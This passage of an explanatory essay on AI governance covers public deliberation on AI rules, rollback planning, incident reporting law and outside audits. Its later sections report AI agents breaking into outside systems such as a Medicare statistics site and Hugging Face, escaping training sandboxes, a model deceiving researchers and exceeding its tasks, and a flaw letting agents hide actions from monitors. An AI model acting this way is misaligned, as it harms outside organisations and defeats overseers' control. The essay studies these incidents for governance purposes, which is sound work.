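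But the government had begun tightening the rules on online advertisements before the assembly met. By October 2023, platforms had to remove suspected fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or face a fine (Taipei Times, 2023). Days before the assembly met, Tang told American visitors that Taiwan would extend identity checks from political advertisements to all advertisements that year. Tang also said the government would use the assembly's results to show legislators what people across parties wanted and ask them to pass the law as soon as possible (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*). This suggests that the assembly's main contribution was political support for an existing plan.

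The fall in advertisements also seems real. *United Against Fraud* (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026) reports that the ministry's scans found 38,139 impersonation advertisements in the worst week of 2024 and about 670 a week in June 2026, a fall of 98%. The scans may miss some advertisements, and comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the change, but the choice of weeks is unlikely to account for all of such a large difference.

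Other accounts explain it without mentioning the assembly. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), an analysis from an American defence institute, credits the new law, a task force spanning several ministries, automated detection and cooperation with companies. Meta credits its own technology, including advertiser verification and face recognition for celebrities, according to Mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*. The Ministry of Digital Affairs also already had a special channel for reporting fake advertisements on behalf of public figures before the law passed.

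Each of these organisations has its own reasons to prefer its explanation, and so does Tang, whose ministry commissioned the assembly. None of them offers independent evidence that the assembly caused the fall. The assembly may have helped the law pass sooner or in a stronger form, and comparing drafts of the bill from before and after March 2024 could check this.

Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. KOCPC's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports a 733% surge in "one-page shopping scams", although a percentage that large can come from a small starting number. An assembly that met again could have asked whether people were losing less money overall, which matters more to them than the number of one type of advertisement.

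### From public opinion to a model's rules

Taiwan's assembly dealt mainly with platforms and the state. Other projects have tried to put public views into the rules a model learns from.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

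Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and favours statements that do well in every group. With two large groups, A and B, a statement's score is approximately

(share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. A rule supported by 95% of A and 10% of B has 86.5% support overall but scores only 0.095. A rule with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks far higher. The minority can therefore keep out a rule it dislikes more easily than it can get its own rule in, because a rule supported by everyone in B but only 15% of A scores 0.15.

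In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic rewrote the widely supported statements as principles and trained a small model to prefer replies that followed them. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well at language and maths. The public version left out statements that divided the groups, including opposing ones on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. The model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

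Taiwan tried something similar in 2023 with online voting and workshops in two cities. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang says participants helped write a constitution for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. But without a comparison of TAIDE before and after, nobody can tell what difference this made. The first concern in the Ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves, a question that changing a model's replies cannot settle.

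In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible replies to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the rules, and OpenAI clarified some of the rules where they differed. It declined or postponed changes concerning erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. Publishing what it turned down was useful because people could then dispute the reasons. The project changed written rules, though, and a developer still has to test whether a model follows them.

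Tang's 2026 talk describes a newer method, a platform called Habermolt where each person teaches an AI agent their views and the limits of what they will accept. The agents then look for a position that most of them can support. In a session with hundreds of agents, 85% favoured aligning AI through democratic processes over giving it fixed values. Tang does not name any developer that had agreed to act on this.

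Agents can represent people who don't have a free afternoon, but those people don't hear the arguments. Hearing them may have turned so many Taiwanese participants against algorithm disclosure. In the same talk, Tang warns that letting AI make every decision is like sending robots to the gym and expecting to get stronger. The warning seems to apply to Habermolt too, unless people argue with their agents' conclusions afterwards.

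### A procedure for the housing system

The city should begin by listing everyone the system could affect, including people who don't appear in its records. Housing officers know who misses appointments, and tenants' groups and disability organisations know who never applies. Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* advises asking people before a product exists, partly to find out whether they need AI at all. It also recommends consulting workers, in this case the housing officers, about automation.

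Next, the city needs a panel. Random invitations are a fair way to begin, but they can miss small groups. If 2% of applicants are deaf, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). In Taiwan, no one from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part, although the organisers had included the islands in the draw. The city should therefore reserve some places and fill them through organisations that people trust. It should pay everyone for their time, regardless of what they say, and cover interpreters and childcare. It should also confirm that each participant is a real person, because networks of AI agents can now imitate a grassroots campaign.

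When the panel disagrees, the city should publish the split, who was on each side, and the minority's reasons in its own words. Suppose members split 30 to 20 over whether medical need should outweigh years on the waiting list. Reporting only "60% support" would be misleading if all the disabled members were among the 20.

The developer can then turn the recommendations into tests. If the panel says nobody should lose their place because they missed a letter while in hospital, the developer can write 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for a hospital stay. Both applications in each pair should get the same rank, and the developer can run the test on every new version. Some recommendations concern the city instead of the software, such as answering every appeal within ten days, and the city can measure whether it meets them.

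Finally, the city should tell the panel what it did with each recommendation, and why. For example, it could send each contributor a link to where it used their words, with a button to say they meant something else. The panel should meet again after the system has been in use for a few months, when it can compare what was promised with the appeals people have filed.

### What participation can't do

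A company can go through all of these steps and change nothing important, for example by asking the public about a chatbot's tone while deciding privately whether to release a dangerous model. Tang proposes that developers promise in advance to adopt an assembly's rules if the process meets agreed standards. That helps only if the participants also control part of the agenda, including whether to build the system. A reasonable sign of real influence is that the organiser has done something it would have preferred not to do. In Taiwan, the assembly supported a law that the government already wanted, so we can't use this test to judge the assembly's influence.

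Majorities can still overrule minorities, even with reserved seats and Polis-style scoring. For example, the housing panel might vote to rank recent immigrants last. The city therefore needs protections that no panel can vote away, such as the law against discrimination, and people need a way to appeal to someone outside the panel.

Participation also takes time. Taiwan's expert advisers met on 6 February 2024, and the ministry presented the results to technology companies ten weeks later, on 17 April. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to business customers a day after its first release. A standing panel would be quicker because its members would already know the subject. Partnership on AI lists permanent advisory boards among its methods. In an emergency, the developer should restrict the system first and consult people afterwards, but much of the hurry to release a system is the company's choice.

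The objection about expertise is harder to answer. A random panel can't determine whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In Taiwan, an afternoon of deliberation raised the average score on a knowledge quiz by only half a question. But experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should accept or which harms deserve attention first. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a meeting where many participants, particularly from poorer countries and frontline work, thought that concern about future catastrophes could draw attention away from discrimination and misinformation that already hurt people. They also noted that people who work with victims are often missing from debates about AI safety.

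For severe dangers, a panel of affected people should be able to add a reason to stop a release but not to waive one. Public enthusiasm for a model's other uses doesn't make it safe if experts find that it gives real help with a biological weapon. Even when experts find no such danger, the people who would bear the remaining risks may still have good grounds to refuse. This rule would sometimes delay a useful system, so it suits severe risks better than everyday disputes.

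It is also doubtful that principles drawn from care would restrain a very capable AI system. Tang separates making one system loyal to its owner from preventing many loyal systems from fighting for different owners, and intends Civic AI mainly for the second problem. Civic AI's safeguards include limits on each system's resources, end dates, and fresh public approval before a system takes on new work. Some people in AI safety have objected that a system with unlimited ambitions would outcompete systems that operate under such limits. Tang concedes that this would happen in a world where attackers have the advantage, and wants to develop technology that gives defenders the advantage. Nobody knows whether such technology is possible against systems far more capable than today's.

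Even current agents don't always stay within their limits. The AI Security Institute found that some acted on the live internet without permission. The 6-Pack can give residents the right to order a shutdown, but engineers have to make sure the system shuts down. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI accepts this division of labour and calls established methods of control "indispensable".

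## Stopping, repairing and answering for a system in use

A right to order a shutdown is of little use if nobody on duty knows who may carry it out or what will run in the system's place. A developer has to decide both before anything goes wrong, because a serious fault rarely leaves time to discuss them.

### Before the fault appears

The usual first repair is to roll back to an earlier version, which must still work. The developer therefore has to keep both the old weights (M in the formula B = f(M, S, C)) and the scaffolding that went with them (S), and run the two together from time to time, because the databases and websites they depend on keep changing. It should keep several versions, because the most recent of these may share the fault, as happened when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, and an older one may lack later protections. For example, if OpenAI had to replace GPT-6 Astra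 with GPT-5.6 Sol, known tricks would work on the replacement far more often.

Rehearsing a rollback can greatly reduce the harm that occurs before it is complete. At full traffic, the imaginary chatbot from the staged release causes 200 cases of harm a day, so a rollback that takes a day allows 200 more cases after the decision to act. If the engineers have practised and can finish in an hour, about eight more cases occur.

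Someone on duty also needs the authority to give the order. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "organizational integrity" to mean an institution's capacity to audit a system, override it, assign responsibility for it and learn from incidents. They warn that a company can formally have human reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene.

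OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

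Under this rule, the company stops the system when in doubt. That makes sense when stopping costs much less than the harm would. If a pause costs c and a real breach would cost L, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds c/L. If a pause costs $10,000 and a breach would cost $2 million, the threshold is 0.5%, so the company should stop even if 99 alarms in 100 are false.

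The rule has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses an agent that acts in seconds. Three teams may also wait for one another, so it would be safer to name one person per shift to decide. By OpenAI's estimate, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so someone will be tempted to cut it back.

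Outsiders often notice a fault first. They need a way to report it without an account, and somebody needs to read the reports, including at weekends, and pass them to the person who can stop the system. The developer can test this by sending in an invented complaint and timing the response.

It should also record near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't. OpenAI describes a model that often kept trying when it hit the limits of its test environment, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In one internal evaluation, it posted results publicly against its instructions. A public post about a training trick does little damage, but the same persistence could cause serious harm inside a hospital's network.

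Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses to NASA, which doesn't license them. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI company could make its engineers a similar promise. It shouldn't set a target for fewer near misses, because the easiest way for engineers to meet the target would be to stop reporting them.

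### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores M and S but does not undo the changes the faulty version made to the context, C. It does not remove published weights from circulation or recall letters an agent has sent. A patient who read a wrong dose may already have taken it.

The developer can log each action an agent takes together with the step that would reverse it, and keep a person in charge of any action that can't be reversed. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting an agent take low-risk actions alone, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring an independent check for the most dangerous. Stopping an agent halfway can do damage, for instance if it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 files and nobody knows which. The agent should therefore work in steps that leave things usable wherever it stops.

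Developers can easily overlook a system's memory when they restore an earlier version. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that what a system stores in one conversation can affect what it does long afterwards. If a faulty version noted that a user "prefers not to hear about side effects", the restored version will read that note and may act on it. The developer should label each memory with the version that wrote it, so that suspect memories can be found and removed.

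To reach people who got bad advice, a developer needs a record of which version answered them. People choose temporary chats partly to avoid leaving a record, so for these chats the developer may have to rely on a public notice.

People may also miss the version they lose, as some of GPT-4o's users did. For an ordinary retirement, the developer can give several weeks' notice and let people save their conversations. If the version has a dangerous fault, the developer can't wait, even if withdrawing it will distress users. But their distress is a reason to withdraw it carefully, by explaining what it withdrew and why, and by telling them where they can find a person to talk to.

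### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics site belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent broke into the site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

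OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
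| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the flaw exists | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. At the time, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. It found the breach only by going back through billions of training and evaluation runs, which it could do because it had kept the records.

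The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the flaw while the people who could repair it did not know about it. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. The company had many incidents to sort through, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But a first warning can be short and incomplete. "Your reporting site has a serious flaw, and details will follow" would have been enough to start the repair.

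The government lost time too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff only noticed the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. Then a weekend passed before they began to check the claim. A phone call to the national cyber security officials would have been harder to miss.

OpenAI admitted at a hearing in October that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government may introduce in 2027.

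Most of the detailed timeline became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for it. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Some showed that its staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Services Australia wasn't a customer and had never agreed to take part in a test, so the usual ways of listening to users would not have included it.

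### The decisions to stop in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI describes the two-week training pause that followed as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable safety risk, and says it did not halt all research.

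The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, previously unknown flaws let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

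This is better than waiting out a fixed period, because the company used the time to attack its own defences and fixed what it found. Afterwards, though, it said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A determined agent might still find a route that is harder to exploit.

In late September OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

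On 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. A model can get better at spreadsheets without getting better at staying within its instructions, so to show that it had repaired the fault, OpenAI would need to put GPT-6.2 through the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 and let outsiders compare the results.

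After its models reached outside organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August account. Halting evaluations protects outsiders, but it also interrupts the work of finding out how dangerous a model is. A company that does this should hold back any release that depends on the missing results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and by mid-November it was days from selling shares to the public.

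The cancelled release is the strongest evidence that a company will give something up for safety, because OpenAI lost a product it had planned to sell. But it protected customers more than anyone else, since cancelling a release doesn't stop employees from using a model. The training pauses did more for bystanders such as Services Australia. By December, OpenAI was training again and had a newer Astra on sale. In each case, the company that stopped also decided when it was safe to restart.

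### The law on testing among the public

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Under Article 57, every member state must offer a regulatory sandbox, where a company can develop and test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The authorities can suspend a test if it poses a significant risk that nobody can sufficiently reduce. The company stays liable for damage to others, but avoids administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith.

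Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The imaginary housing system would probably count as high-risk, because it helps decide who gets an essential public service. Its developer would need an approved plan and could test for six months, with one extension of up to six more. The developer would also have to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

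That last condition is hard to meet, because once the city has given a flat to one family, it can't easily give it to another that the software wrongly ranked lower. The city could meet the condition by letting officers decide as before while the software produces rankings that nobody acts on.

Article 61 requires informed consent. Participants must be told the test's purpose, its expected duration, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalized. Articles 60 and 61 don't cover an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot's personality, because the Act doesn't classify most general chatbots as high-risk.

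Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice under the Act sets deadlines for these developers' reports, including five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

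The Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of Articles 72 and 73 applies to high-risk systems, so in practice it is postponed to the same dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority works more informally. In its AI Live Testing scheme, firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers volunteer to try it with the regulator's support. The first group, announced in December 2025, included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The firms remain bound by the usual rules, including a duty to seek good outcomes for ordinary customers. The scheme lets the regulator learn early how such systems behave, but only from firms that volunteer.

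The United States has no general federal law on testing AI among the public. Federal rules on research with human subjects cover studies that the government funds or that support an application to the Food and Drug Administration, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices after the fact. At the state level, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

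| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, Article 55 | "Without undue delay", with deadlines in the code of practice |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

The deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can leave them unreported without missing a deadline. At the Medicare site, a five-day limit would have brought the warning forward by more than three weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the incident was discovered.

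The definitions of a reportable incident matter even more than the deadlines. California's mostly depend on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified, and near misses generally don't either. A better rule would require a developer whose agent enters an outside system without permission to tell the system's owner within a day or two, even if no one was hurt. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

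### When a product test needs consent

Companies run A/B tests all the time, and trivial ones, such as changing a button's colour, don't require consent. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer points out that people often accept a company giving an untested feature to everyone, but object when it gives the feature to half of them and measures the result. She calls this the "A/B illusion". The test exposes fewer people and the company learns more from it, so randomisation alone can't make a test wrong.

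But some tests go too far. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether moods spread through the network. The effects were tiny. When the results came out in 2014, many people were angry that the company had tried to alter their feelings without asking.

A reasonable rule is to require informed consent only if a test exposes people to a substantial risk they wouldn't face in ordinary use, or gives some of them a version the developer suspects is worse for them. If a company gives a new model to 1% of users, expects it to be at least as safe as the old one, and can withdraw it quickly, telling users and letting them switch back should be enough. If the company makes a companion chatbot warmer for some lonely users to see whether they withdraw from their friends, it needs their informed consent. The two 2025 trials of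 chatbot use recruited participants for that kind of study.

Meta's tests of more engaging characters are an intermediate case. Each lasted only a week, but Meta wanted people to use the characters more, and heavier use of a companion harms some people. At the least, users should know about such tests and be able to refuse without losing access to the product. Accepting a long list of terms years earlier doesn't show that someone understood a particular test. Children and people in a crisis may not be able to give valid consent at all.

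Asking for consent can distort the results. If recent immigrants distrust the city and refuse to join the housing trial, the developer will learn little about how its software treats them. It shouldn't enrol them without their consent, but it can work through organisations they trust, or test the software on old applications with the names removed, which affects nobody's place in the queue.

People who never use a system usually can't consent to it. The developer can't ask every website owner whether an agent may try to break in, so it has to stop the agent from trying.

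### What outside auditors can see

An outside auditor can check whether a developer's account of its system is true. Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by their access. Researchers and users typically have "black-box" access, so they can send the system inputs and study its replies. Trusted outside firms may have "grey-box" access, which also lets them see documents and run tests under controlled conditions. Internal teams have "white-box" access, so they can examine the training data and the model's workings, and regulators may get some of this access too.

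Each group can notice things the others miss. A black-box tester can find that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but can't tell how often real users get it. An internal team can count those answers, but has an incentive to please its employer.

The auditor also needs a clear standard. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that its risk scores meant the same thing for every group. An example with invented numbers shows how both claims can be true.

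| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high-risk | 80 | 20 |
| Share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of those who don't reoffend but got the label | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, which supports the developer. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than six times as likely to get the label as those in the other group, which supports ProPublica. More data won't settle which comparison matters, so the people affected should help decide before the audit begins.

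A live system also needs repeated checks, but each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a system every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. With a 0.1% chance each week, the yearly chance falls to about 5%, but the auditor needs more data to catch a real fault as quickly.

A good audit can find faults that nobody would find by looking at one part of a system alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an audit of ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When the testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

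In 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried a closer form of access by each sending one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. One of these, which nobody could have found by chatting with the product, could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

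The terms limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published in October.

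OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but much less reason to withhold how many serious faults there were, how long each went unfixed, or whether someone independent tested the fix. An auditor of a system in use should be able to publish those facts without the company's approval. The auditor also needs records of near misses, the version history, and a sample of real conversations with personal details removed. The sample should be random so that the company can't choose what the auditor sees, and the auditor can read it on the company's premises to protect privacy.

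### Keeping the safety argument current

Engineers in dangerous industries bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers begin the safety case when development starts and keep revising it until they retire the system.

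Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI because most concentrate on the decision to release. Such a case tends to argue that a model is safe because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues accept that some AI researchers also discuss earlier and later stages, but think they do so in little depth.

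Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He has a point, since someone who must argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They share his worry about "paper safety", in which a company uses a document merely to approve what it has already decided. A developer could reduce the danger by paying someone outside the project to attack the argument.

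It also helps to write down what would prove each claim wrong. Suppose a safety case rests on the claim that agents in training can't reach the internet. The configuration error at OpenAI in September would have refuted that claim and removed the support for every conclusion that depended on it, such as that training runs can't harm outsiders. The people responsible should then stop the work that relies on those conclusions until they have repaired the argument as well as the software.

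Smaller changes can also undermine a case. If GOV.UK Chat began to help people fill in benefit claims, its record of answering general questions would be weak evidence that it was safe for the new task. A developer should review the case whenever it adds a tool or a group of users, and after every serious incident, near miss or audit finding. It should also set an expiry date, because C changes even when nobody changes the software. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it was up to and including 21 July. OpenAI had expanded it by the time they published three months later, so the faults and strengths they found were no longer a reliable guide to the system in use.

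The last revision should cover the system's retirement. Someone still has to answer complaints about decisions it made, decide what happens to the memories it stored, and keep enough records to investigate a harm discovered a year later.
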